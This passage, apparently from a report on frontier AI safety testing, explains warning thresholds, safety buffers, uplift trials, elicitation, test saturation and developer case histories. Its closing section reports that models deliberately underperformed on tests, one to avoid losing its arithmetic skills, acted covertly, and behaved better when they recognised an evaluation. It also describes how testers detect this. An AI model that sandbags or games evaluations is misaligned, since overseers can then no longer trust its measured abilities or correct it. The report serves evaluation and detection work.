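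Google's 2024 buffer was the same size as its testing interval. If a model fell just short of the warning threshold and then gained the full sixfold increase, it would be at the critical level by the next test. Three months of better fine-tuning in the same period could take it past that level. Google promised to pause development or deployment if safeguards were not ready, but in this worst case the pause would come too late.

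The time needed for safeguards affects the required buffer more than the testing interval does. The table gives the buffer for e = 1.5 and g = 10.

| Time to build safeguards while training continues | Buffer if tests come every 4x | Buffer if tests come every 2x |
|---|---|---|
| None (training stops) | 6 | 3 |
| 3 months | 11 | 5 |
| 6 months | 19 | 9 |
| 12 months | 60 | 30 |
| 20 months | 280 | 140 |

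The last row uses the time between Anthropic's first description of its third-level safeguards and their activation. It is hard to imagine a useful test that could warn of a dangerous ability when models still need 280 times as much effective compute to reach it. A developer whose safeguards take this long must start building them well before the warning, or be willing to pause. The sixfold buffer made sense for Anthropic in 2023 because the company had promised to pause. It no longer makes that promise unconditionally, so it needs either a larger buffer or safeguards ready in advance.

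The example assumes a reasonable annual growth rate. Anthropic roughly estimated in 2024 that effective compute at the frontier had grown 35-fold a year since 2018. It multiplied 4.2 for more computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and an informally guessed 3 for improvements made after the main training. The buffer calculation already counts those last improvements under e, so they should be left out of the growth rate. Without them, Anthropic's estimate is about 12-fold growth a year, which gives a buffer of 21 instead of 19.

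### What the calculation assumes

The most questionable assumption is that the capability threshold lies at a known point on the scale of effective compute. A developer can observe the test result at which the warning fires, but no model has reached the threshold yet, so the developer has to guess the distance between them. It can use the formula to calculate how large a buffer it needs, but not to confirm that its tests provide that buffer.

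The other assumptions are easier to adjust:

- Testing takes no time. In 2024 Anthropic wanted to finish a full assessment and reach a decision within about a month. An extra month raises the buffer in the example from 19 to 23.
- The testers bring out the model's full ability. If they get only the performance of a model with half the effective compute, the required buffer doubles.
- Growth is steady. A new training method could bring a year's progress in a few weeks, which is why OpenAI's 2023 rule included tests after a breakthrough.
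- Work on the safeguards begins only when the warning fires. OpenAI now says it will start as soon as a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision, and this makes L shorter.

Errors in these quantities multiply. A developer that is wrong by a factor of two about each of the interval, the later improvements and the growth during L could be wrong by a factor of eight about the buffer. It would be safer to calculate the buffer with pessimistic values as well as likely ones.

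### Why effective compute has become a poorer yardstick

In 2023 Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute through measures such as cross-entropy loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. If a new model predicts text as well as an older design would have with four times the computation, its effective compute has grown fourfold. This worked reasonably well while most progress came from training larger models on more text, because a developer could also estimate the size of the next step before a training run.

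Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that leads to success. This can make a model much better at, say, repairing software without making it better at predicting text. Search tools and more computation per task can also improve its results without changing the model. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it had no metric for the effect of such improvements, and used calendar time instead.

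In April 2025, OpenAI observed that advances in reasoning can bring new capabilities with less training than before. It could now improve its models more often, and "sometimes without major new training runs" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A rule that requires a test after a fourfold increase in training may then never trigger one, even as the models become more dangerous. OpenAI responded by building automated tests that it could run at this faster pace, with occasional expert studies to check that the tests measured the right things.

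Effective compute also puts all of a model's abilities on one scale, so a developer might train a model intensively in virology and raise its overall figure very little. In 2024, Anthropic planned to make the measure more relevant by tracking a weighted mixture of data from areas such as coding and science. But the more closely the measure follows particular abilities, the harder it is to predict from the size of a planned training run.

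Developers have several replacements, each with its own weakness.

Testing at fixed calendar intervals is simple, and outsiders can check whether the developer kept to the schedule. But the same interval covers more progress when progress is fast. In six months, effective compute increases by a factor of about 3 if it grows tenfold a year, and by a factor of 10 if it grows a hundredfold a year.

A capability index combines the results of many tests into one number, and the developer tests for dangerous abilities whenever that number rises by a set amount. Google now does something similar after each round of post-training, using general benchmarks and the model's characteristics to decide whether to run a full assessment. An index reflects progress from any source, including reinforcement learning, but it can miss a specialised ability and becomes less informative once models answer nearly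 every question correctly.

Forecasts are the only forward-looking replacement. In 2023 OpenAI required itself to strengthen its security in time if it forecast that a model would reach High. It also planned a "preparedness roadmap" based on trends in dangerous capabilities. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a test result, especially for people who want to continue training.

It is probably best to combine these methods and test whenever any one of them requires it, and also before each move from research to internal use and from internal use to release. The buffer can then be expressed in months. A developer that tests every three months, allows two months of progress for later improvements and needs six months for safeguards must set its warning line so that a model would cross it at least 11 months before reaching the threshold. The developer needs a forecast to judge whether the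 line is that far ahead.

### Three ways a warning can fail

If a developer tests too rarely, a model can pass both the warning line and the threshold before the next test. This is the easiest failure to correct, since the developer can shorten the interval or run an automated test that needs few resources more often. In 2023, Anthropic planned that if a model had already passed the next level during training, the company would restrict access to the weights, investigate, and change its policy to make a repeat less likely, for example by testing more often.

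The gap between the early ability and the dangerous one can also be too small. The warning then fires on time, but the safeguards still need months of work when the model reaches the threshold. More frequent testing helps only a little. With the earlier numbers, even a developer that tested continuously would need a buffer of nearly 5 (1.5 × 10^0.5). If the gap is smaller than that, the developer has to find an ability that appears earlier, prepare the safeguards in advance or stop training.

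In the worst case, the dangerous ability has no precursor to test for, or models become dangerous by a route that the warning tests do not cover. Testing more often would not help, because each test would give the same reassuring result. Measures of how much automation has sped up AI research have a related weakness, since they may only confirm the speedup after it has happened.

A developer that is surprised by a new model can find out which failure occurred by running the relevant tests again on saved copies of earlier models, with the best elicitation it now has. If a copy from between two rounds of testing passes the warning test but lacks the dangerous ability, the developer tested too rarely. If a model passed the warning test in an earlier round and the developer still ran out of time, the gap between the warning and the dangerous ability was too small. If none of the older models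 shows any sign of the ability, even on new and easier tasks, there may have been nothing to detect.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

People worry that there may be no early sign, partly because language models have seemed to gain abilities abruptly. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected examples, including arithmetic, in which performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. A developer could not have predicted these rises by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

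Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often came from how researchers scored the tests. If a model gets credit only for a completely correct answer, the score can miss steady progress on the parts. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

Scoring each step of a task gives a developer an earlier warning than recording only finished tasks, because gradual improvement at each step can produce a sudden rise in the completion rate. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get all of them right, and its chance of success is the same at each step. If that chance is 80%, the model completes the task about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). At 95%, it completes the task about 60% of the time.

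However, the danger can rise suddenly even when partial-credit scores rise gradually. An attacker who needs all ten steps to work gets little from a model that usually fails at one of them, but may get a great deal from a slightly better one. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument supports looking for early signs, but it does not show that a developer will have long to act on them. The developer must also work out what the steps are before it can score them.

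Researchers have had some success predicting abilities before they appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning weaker models on a task made the ability appear at an earlier stage. They used this to predict when models without the fine-tuning would gain it, in some cases for models trained with up to four times as much computation. A fourfold increase is about one testing interval under Anthropic's old rule, and far less than the 19-fold buffer in the example.

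Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance on particular tasks improved predictably with scale in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. A developer that has found a smooth curve in one setting should therefore be reluctant to rely on it in another.

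Predictions can be better when there is a long record of results from many models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair. By then, Anthropic had reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5. An error of six points would be small enough for planning, but a new test for a dangerous ability has no such record of past scores, and a forecast of its scores would still not show how far they are from the threshold.

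Developers can therefore anticipate some new abilities, but not all of them. They have the best chance of doing so if they score each part of a task, fine-tune weaker models to look for an ability early, and treat predictions beyond the next test as very uncertain.

### OpenAI's biology warning in 2025

OpenAI's approach to its High threshold in biology is one of the few real cases in which outsiders can measure how much time a warning gave.

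In February 2025, in its deep research system card, OpenAI said that several evaluations showed its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In April it wrote that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in biology, but that systems with the potential for severe harm would come soon. On 18 June, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, it said it expected upcoming models to reach High and described the safeguards it was preparing.

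On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer to complete tasks. It was the first model the company had treated as High, and the designation covered biology and chemistry. This was a precaution, since OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The June notice came 29 days before the designation, and the February warning came nearly five months before it. A month would hardly have been enough to design, build and test the safeguards from scratch. OpenAI had them in place at release only because it had started earlier, so the June notice mainly helped outsiders, who learned that a High model was close.

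These dates give the time between OpenAI's public statements and its decision, which may differ from the time between the warning line and the threshold. The company may have seen signs internally before February, and the model may not have reached High in July. But if effective compute was growing tenfold a year, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.6 in five months. That is much less than the sixfold buffer that even a developer willing to stop would need in the earlier example.

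A developer may have only months between one threshold and the next. In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from its first High designation to its first Critical one in about seven months during 2026. A developer that starts work on the safeguards for Critical only once a model reaches High may have to finish them in that time or stop training.

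## Building the warning tests and setting their pass marks

Once a developer has defined a threshold and chosen a safety buffer, it needs tasks to give its models and a score at which to act. The tasks must be safe to run and easier than the real attack, but related closely enough to it that a model unable to do them could not help with the attack.

### From a threshold to a test

Designing a test takes five steps.

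1. Break the threat into tasks. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.
2. Pick tasks that an attacker would need the model to do, but that are easier than the whole attack.
3. Choose a form: questions, tasks for an agent (a model that acts through software tools), probing by experts, or a trial with volunteers.
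4. Fix the pass mark before the run. A pass is bad news here, because it means the model has reached the warning line.
5. Write down which result would justify a rule-out.

The second step matters most. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers behind the frontier, sets two conditions for a useful task. A model that can't do the task very likely lacks the dangerous ability, and the model being tested can't do it even after a serious effort to make it succeed.

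The virologists' 100 questions from the earlier example are meant to work this way, so a low score on them is more informative than a high one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the knowledge in the company's multiple-choice questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause harm.

The reasoning fails if the task isn't necessary. A model might be bad at troubleshooting laboratory faults and still help a novice by finding a route that avoids the difficult experiment. For each task, testers should therefore ask how an attacker could succeed with a model that fails it.

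Each form of test has its own weakness, so developers usually combine several.

| Form | What the testers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Count the model's correct answers | Knowing an answer is different from helping someone use it |
| Agent task | Give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice network | Realistic tasks are hard to build, and the model may find a shortcut |
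| Expert red-teaming | Experts play the attacker and judge what the model adds to an internet search | The result depends on their judgement, and experts are poor stand-ins for novices |
| Uplift trial | Compare people who have the model with people who don't | It is slow and expensive, so it usually involves few people |

METR's template has two numbers for the pass mark. The "early warning threshold" is a score below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the ability would score. The safety buffer is the gap between them in points.

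Suppose experts think a model that could coach a novice would get at least 90 of the 100 questions right, and scores have been rising by 2.5 points a month. A developer that needs 11 months' warning, as in the earlier calculation, should set its line at 90 − 11 × 2.5, or about 62. The example's line of 60 is just low enough. If scores rose by five points a month, the line would have to be 35.

The same percentage can reflect very different levels of skill on different tests. METR lists reference scores for two sets of questions about laboratory protocols. Human experts got 79% on one and an average of 38.4% on the other, where OpenAI's o1 model scored 33%. A pass mark of 60% would be well below expert level on the first test and far above it on the second. METR leaves the pass marks blank for each company to fill in, but recommends setting them significantly below the scores of both the experts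 and the reference models.

Chance also affects the score. A model that can answer 60% of all such questions could easily get anywhere from 50 to 70 right on a set of 100. Google DeepMind asks each question several times and shuffles the answer choices. This reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but the score still depends partly on which questions happened to be chosen.

A rule-out condition should allow for this. The developer in the example might write that it will rule out the threshold if an unrestricted version of the model, with search tools and after two weeks of work on prompts and further training, gets fewer than 50 questions right. If the model scores between 50 and 60, the developer would add more questions or use a different test. Without such a statement, people will have to interpret a score of 57 when they already know which interpretation would delay the release.

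Google has made the alert thresholds for its early warning evaluations less definite. It defined them in September 2025, but since April 2026 it has said that they may also draw on expert assessments and other information. This lets the company use evidence that test scores don't capture, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Cheap tests first, deeper tests when they fire

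An expert study of every model would take too long, so developers run quick tests on all of them and deeper tests on the models that score highly.

OpenAI's first stage consists of automated tests it calls "scalable evaluations", each with its own indicative threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may stop without a deep dive.

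METR makes the first stage stricter. A developer can rely on low-effort tests only while its models are below a mark for general ability, are below a set of "pre-hazard thresholds" for dangerous subjects, and have had no special training on chemical or biological data. When any of these conditions stops being true, the developer must start the full evaluation process and repeat it after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months.

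*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) also separates preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The distinction guards against announcing a danger based on a multiple-choice score alone, and against treating initial screening that found no warning signs as a thorough investigation.

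The first stage should produce plenty of false alarms, because the second stage can correct them but never tests a dangerous model that the first one missed. If each stage catches 90% of the dangerous models it tests, the two together catch only 81%. Lowering the first stage's pass mark until that stage catches 99% raises the total to 89%, but sends more harmless models to the second stage. Developers also need to run the second-stage tests now and then on models that did not trigger them, because they have no other way to learn how many dangerous models the first stage misses.

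METR's template suggests setting pre-hazard thresholds below the capabilities of early-2024 frontier models, and every leading developer's newest models are now well beyond that level. A quick first test with such a low threshold would trigger further testing for every new model at these companies, so they would need a harder first test to save any work.

### An uplift trial, worked through

In May 2025, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included every form of test in the table above. Anthropic asked the models questions about virology and bioweapons, gave them computational biology tasks, had experts red-team them, and ran uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons. Because of the results, it applied its third-level safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution.

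An uplift trial comes closest to measuring the threat because it tests what people can do with the model. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works.

The developer recruits 20 people with undergraduate science degrees and randomly assigns them to two groups of ten. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use a version of the model that does not refuse. Everyone gets two days to do a safe task that needs the same skills as the dangerous one. Graders then decide whether each person succeeded, without knowing who had the model.

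Before the trial, the developer writes down that a threefold increase in success would be too much. It will rule out the model having reached the threshold only if the whole 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) lies below three. If the best estimate is three or more, it will treat the model as having reached the threshold, and it will treat any other result as undecided.

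Two people succeed without the model and five with it. The **uplift ratio** is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, here 50% / 20% = 2.5. That is below three, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 10, so the model may have been no help or may have made success ten times as likely.

| People in each group | Successes without the model | Successes with the model | Uplift ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
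|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.6 to 10 |
| 40 | 8 | 20 | 2.5 | 1.3 to 5.0 |
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 2.5 | 1.6 to 3.9 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 5.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.7 |

The fourth row is the most worrying. With ten people in each group, the developer couldn't make a rule-out even if the model gave no help at all, and it could have worked this out before recruiting anyone. Small trials can rarely support a rule-out, though they can still raise an alarm. Giving each participant partial marks helps because it records more information than success or failure, but the graders then have to decide what score counts as dangerous.

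The ratio also depends on how hard the task is. If 40% of people succeed without the model, the ratio can't exceed 2.5, so no model could reach a pass mark of three. If only 1% succeed without it, a rise to 4% gives a ratio of four, although nearly everyone still fails. Developers should therefore set marks for the absolute success rate as well as for the ratio.

A good result on a written task may not carry over to laboratory work. Google DeepMind acknowledged that model evaluations are often "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where practical skill matters. For its decision on Gemini 3 Pro, it considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The Frontier Model Forum co-funded and coordinated the trial. The models used included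 Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a generation older than Gemini 3 Pro.

The Opus 4 decision prompted Ho and Berg, of the research institute Epoch AI, to ask whether such evaluations actually show whether a model could enable an amateur to develop a bioweapon. A developer can make a precautionary designation with only enough evidence to doubt that the model is safe. Anthropic gave this reason for its decision, saying that improving test results had left it unable to confidently rule out that Opus 4 could provide such help. The same evidence would have been too weak to show that Opus 4 had the ability.

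By 2026 Anthropic was testing for its novel-weapons threshold. It ran automated and human-run evaluations on Claude Mythos 5.1 and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that conclusion and pointed out that it depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of was an RNA design task that Anthropic introduced in May with Claude Opus 4.8.

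Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 needed stronger evidence than its decision on Opus 4. Because it applied the safeguards to Opus 4, a mistake in the tests would at worst have led to unnecessary precautions. For Mythos 5.1 it ruled out the dangerous ability, so a mistake could leave a dangerous model without the protections it needs. But that ability is much harder to test, because a developer can find 200 science graduates for a trial but not 200 well-funded teams of recent PhDs, each missing one specialist.

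### What Google DeepMind did when its alerts fired

Among developers whose models have reached a warning threshold, Google DeepMind has published the longest series of results. Its first alert was for the critical level in cybersecurity, at which a model gives substantial help with high-impact attacks.

To build its main cyber test, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts what each phase had cost the attackers. It identified four skills that a model would need to reduce those costs: reconnaissance, making tools, using them, and staying hidden. An outside partner helped it write 50 challenges that test these skills, 12 of them hard.

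Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold in 2025, as did Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) says that neither had reached the critical level, and that the company had put safeguards in place and was testing more often.

Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, so those challenges could measure little further improvement. The company had expected this and had prepared 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the critical level, and kept its safeguards in place.

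This is a good example of using a second test to answer a question that the first had left open, but the score of zero is less precise than it looks. If the 13 challenges are typical of realistic attacks, a model that could complete a fifth of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 13. The company also called these results preliminary. The test counts only complete attacks, so it has the same weakness as the ten-step task in the previous section.

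In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. By then, at least four models had triggered the alert. An alert that every new model triggers gives the company no information about the latest one, so the company would need to set a new threshold on the harder challenges.

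The first alert in biology was harder to resolve. Google DeepMind found in August 2025 that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge, in some scenarios, to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company could not yet say whether the model had reached the critical level. It released the model anyway, with measures to block dangerous answers, monitor for misuse and act against abusive accounts, and had its own testers try to defeat these safeguards. Protection for the model's weights already met the company's standard for the critical level. After further analysis, it concluded that Deep Think had not reached that level.

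The company was right to apply the safeguards before finishing the analysis, because the reverse order would have exposed the public to the risk while the company was still deciding.

Three months later, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro, unlike the August model, had not reached the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on one set of biology questions and about the same on a virology test. Between the two releases, the company had changed its definition of the critical level. In August, a model had to give significant help with scientific protocols, substantially increasing a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. By November, it had to give low- to medium-resourced actors enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

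Google DeepMind considers the new version better calibrated to real harm, and its other tests support the decision. Experts found the model mostly saved time. Outside testers thought it gave people with little training minimal help and sometimes made things worse for them. Still, nobody outside the company can tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the August alert. A developer that changes an alert threshold from one model to the next should report the new model's result against both versions.

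Google's April 2026 rules also allow it to respond to an alert by updating the alert threshold, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible when a harder test has shown that the old threshold was too low. Requiring such a test every time would be safer, because without one Google would be judging whether the model is still far from the critical level while under pressure to release it.

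Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026 with its newest frontier model. In the main finding, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the critical levels in both cybersecurity and biology. It says the same of a lower tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. In response, it added safeguards, including a system for monitoring agents.

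Over about 16 months, Google DeepMind went from confidently ruling out the next capability level, with an alert in one area, to having unresolved doubts in three areas. "Approaching" is weaker than "reached" and could cover quite different situations, but the company strengthened its safeguards before it was certain.

### When testers try too little

All these results depend on elicitation, so even a model that hides nothing can score badly if the testers try too little. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk from the time of Gemini 1.5, a Google DeepMind researcher said that a few weeks of deliberate elicitation had raised the company's results by about another 30%, more than the roughly 20% gained on most tests in the previous step from one Gemini model to the next.

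The low-refusal versions mentioned earlier remove the simplest cause of a low score, which is refusals. A model that refuses 40 of the 100 virology questions can't get more than 60 right, even if it could have answered all 100 correctly.

Tools and instructions matter most in agent tasks. Google DeepMind lets its model run commands and scripts, search the web, and revise its plan as it works. METR suggests trying several such set-ups, including teams of agents. It also suggests reading the transcripts for simple failures, because a model that failed by mistyping a file name may still be able to break into a network.

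Allowing repeated attempts can greatly increase a model's chance of solving a test task. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds on average once in a hundred attempts has about a 10% chance of solving the task with ten attempts and about 87% with 200. Google DeepMind gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each cyber challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds.

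A model that fails all 200 attempts at a task could still have a success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt, and one that fails all ten could have a rate of up to 26%. The number of attempts in a test should therefore reflect the threat. Someone attacking a website may be able to try thousands of times, whereas someone growing a pathogen can't repeat every failed experiment.

A model can also do better if it uses more computation on a single answer. Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think scored 34.8% on a difficult general test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 60.7% compared with 31.6% on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Deep Think also had additional training, so longer thinking explains only part of these gains. Even so, the first biology alert came from a more intensive version of an existing family of models. A developer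 that tests only the standard version may miss what the intensive one can do.

Further training is the most expensive measure and the hardest to judge. A thief with the weights could train the model to attempt harmful tasks, and METR expects testers to match that effort. OpenAI adjusts its testing effort to the access people will have, and would include such training if it planned to release the weights. But a thief could steal weights the company never planned to release, so a test for a threshold that also calls for strong security should include further training anyway.

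Developers can't try every way of eliciting a capability, so the best sign that they have tested enough is that more work no longer improves the score. METR recommends measuring how results change with elicitation effort as well as with training computation. If the score rose from 40 to 50 in the first week of testing and from 50 to 58 in the second, it would be premature to rule out the model reaching 60.

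Testers must also have the right version of the model. Google DeepMind ran its full biology evaluations on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited tests on the version it released. It had used general tests to check that the final version was not materially more capable. This is reasonable when time is short, but general tests might miss a gain in one dangerous subject.

### Tests that have become too easy or too hard

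A test is **saturated** when models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Every warning test will saturate if models keep improving, because its tasks are easier than the threat it tests for. Google DeepMind has retired several older cyber tests because they added little to its newer one. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have also saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of that report.

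When a model saturates a test by getting nearly all the tasks right, the test can no longer rule out that the model is dangerous, but it doesn't show that it is. The developer can then build a harder test, apply the safeguards as a precaution, or rely on other evidence. Building a harder test takes months, so developers should start when models get about half the tasks right.

A test so hard that every model scores zero also gives no warning. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a Google DeepMind researcher described three ways to measure partial progress. Testers can score subtasks and use those scores to predict the result for the whole task. A person can choose the best of several actions the model proposes at each step. Or testers can show the model a human solution and measure how likely the model was to produce it.

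The researchers hoped to combine these into one number, the bits of help that a model needs. Choosing the best of eight proposals supplies at most three bits, because 2³ = 8. If a human supplies a step that the model had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing itself, that counts as ten bits. If the total fell from 60 bits to 40 and then to 20 in successive models, developers could see success approaching well before any model finished the task. The researcher said at the time that very little work was being done on such measures.

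Another problem is contamination, where test questions or answers end up in the training data and the model can remember answers instead of working them out. This raises the score, which can set off the warning too early. Once testers suspect contamination, they may also dismiss a real improvement as memory. Keeping the questions private helps. Google DeepMind withholds the prompts in some of its general safety tests from the teams that develop the model, so that nobody can train to the test. Testers can also check for contamination by using new questions written after the training data was collected.

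A model may also solve a task in a way the testers did not intend. Gemini 3 Pro found shortcuts in two of the 11 hard cyber challenges it solved. Experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have succeeded without the shortcuts, and counted both. This was the cautious choice, because a count of nine would have been somewhat less worrying and given the company less reason to look further.

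### When the rule-out rests on expert opinion

As automated tests saturate, developers rely more on experts to make the decision. Experts notice things a score leaves out, such as shortcuts, and can judge whether an answer would help a real attacker. Google DeepMind describes its decision on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as holistic and expert-led. OpenAI also combines test results with a holistic judgement of all the evidence.

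thezvi objects that this approach works in a company with a strong safety culture and "utterly fails" in one that only wants to look safe. He thinks that the practical decisions of the three leading developers have been reasonable so far, but notes that none of them is willing to commit to anything. His criticism of Anthropic is more specific. In a post on its August 2026 assessment, thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says that the company repeatedly concedes versions of his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged.

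METR (2026) had access to non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's February case on automated AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a small and poorly framed staff survey. An outside reviewer with such access can find faults in a judgement that the public could not have checked.

Expert opinion is probably unavoidable for the highest thresholds, where no trial can reproduce the threat, but developers can make that opinion easier to check. They can ask the experts beforehand what would change their minds, and record each expert's view before the group discusses it. Some of the experts should have no stake in the release. Developers can also mix in answers from an older model without saying which is which. If the experts can't tell the new model from one already judged safe, their opinion is evidence that the new model hasn't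 reached the threshold. If they find the new model clearly more useful, a low test score should not be enough to reach that conclusion.

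## Testing a model that may hide what it can do

In the running example, the model got 25 of the 100 virology questions right, well below the warning line of 60. The model may know almost no virology, since random guessing would also get about 25 right if each question offers four answers, but a model that knew every answer could get the same score by deliberately answering 75 questions wrong.

Most testing errors are about as likely for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, makes scores least reliable for dangerous models, because a model can only hide an ability it has.

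### Four explanations for a low score

| Explanation | What happens in the test | What would raise the score | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model tries and fails | Only teaching it the subject | It also fails related tasks, and nothing the testers try helps |
| Weak elicitation | The model tries without the tools, time or instructions it needs | Better prompts and tools, more attempts | The score rises gradually as the testers do more work |
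| Refusal | The model declines or gives an evasive answer | A version trained not to refuse | It answers harmless questions of the same difficulty |
| Sandbagging | The model could do better and doesn't | Training on correct answers, or lower stakes | The score depends on what the model thinks will follow from it |

Refusals are usually visible in the transcripts. Weak elicitation and sandbagging are much harder to tell apart, because a little extra training can raise the score in both cases. The difference hardly affects the decision about safeguards, since either way the model can do more than it showed on the test. But it matters a great deal for the developer's other conclusions about the model, because a model that hid its knowledge of virology may have hidden other things too.

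A model can also underperform without any goal of its own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that a developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppress it. Training a model not to refuse may also teach it to give poor answers instead of refusing openly. A malicious developer could train a model to underperform on safety tests.

Psychologists have long had to identify patients who fake memory loss, and one of their methods uses multiple-choice tests. Someone who doesn't know the answers scores at about chance, so someone who scores well below chance must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser would get fewer than 15 right less than 1% of the time.

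Cacioli's *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models that had been told to underperform. The models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, which leaves the score near chance if the correct answers are spread evenly. Testers can look for this habit by shuffling the options, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns against using it as the only sign of sandbagging. A more capable model could aim for a score of 55, which is below the warning line and looks like honest partial knowledge.

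Testers can also change the stakes and keep the questions the same. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes such a test for models instructed to underperform covertly on dangerous-capability evaluations. In one condition, the model gets only a data-analysis question. In the other, it is also told that it has already answered ten questions correctly and that models with more than ten correct answers will lose some of their abilities. A model that can't do the analysis should fail in both conditions, whereas one that is protecting its abilities should do worse in the second. Testers learn nothing from the comparison if the model holds back in both conditions. *Propensities Please* notes that sandbagging is measured against the model's true ability, which may be unknown.

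### Evidence that models underperform or recognise tests

Two studies from 2024 showed that language models could sandbag, meaning deliberately do worse on a test than they are able to. In one, *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues instructed models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while still answering general questions well. Because the models were following instructions, this showed only that they were able to sandbag.

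Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined whether models would deliberately underperform without being told to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test and a document stating that a high score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when high scores had no bad consequences and 34% when they did. The scenario was artificial, since models rarely find a document in practice that explains how to avoid being changed. But an evaluator who saw only the 34% would have badly underestimated the model's arithmetic skills.

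In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that new training had reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% of test runs. But the models were less likely to act covertly when they recognised an evaluation, so the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models getting better at recognising tests.

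Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model look better behaved in a study of its behavior. In a test of dangerous abilities, it could make the model look less capable. Recognition alone doesn't cause either effect, because a model may notice the test and still behave as usual or try its best.

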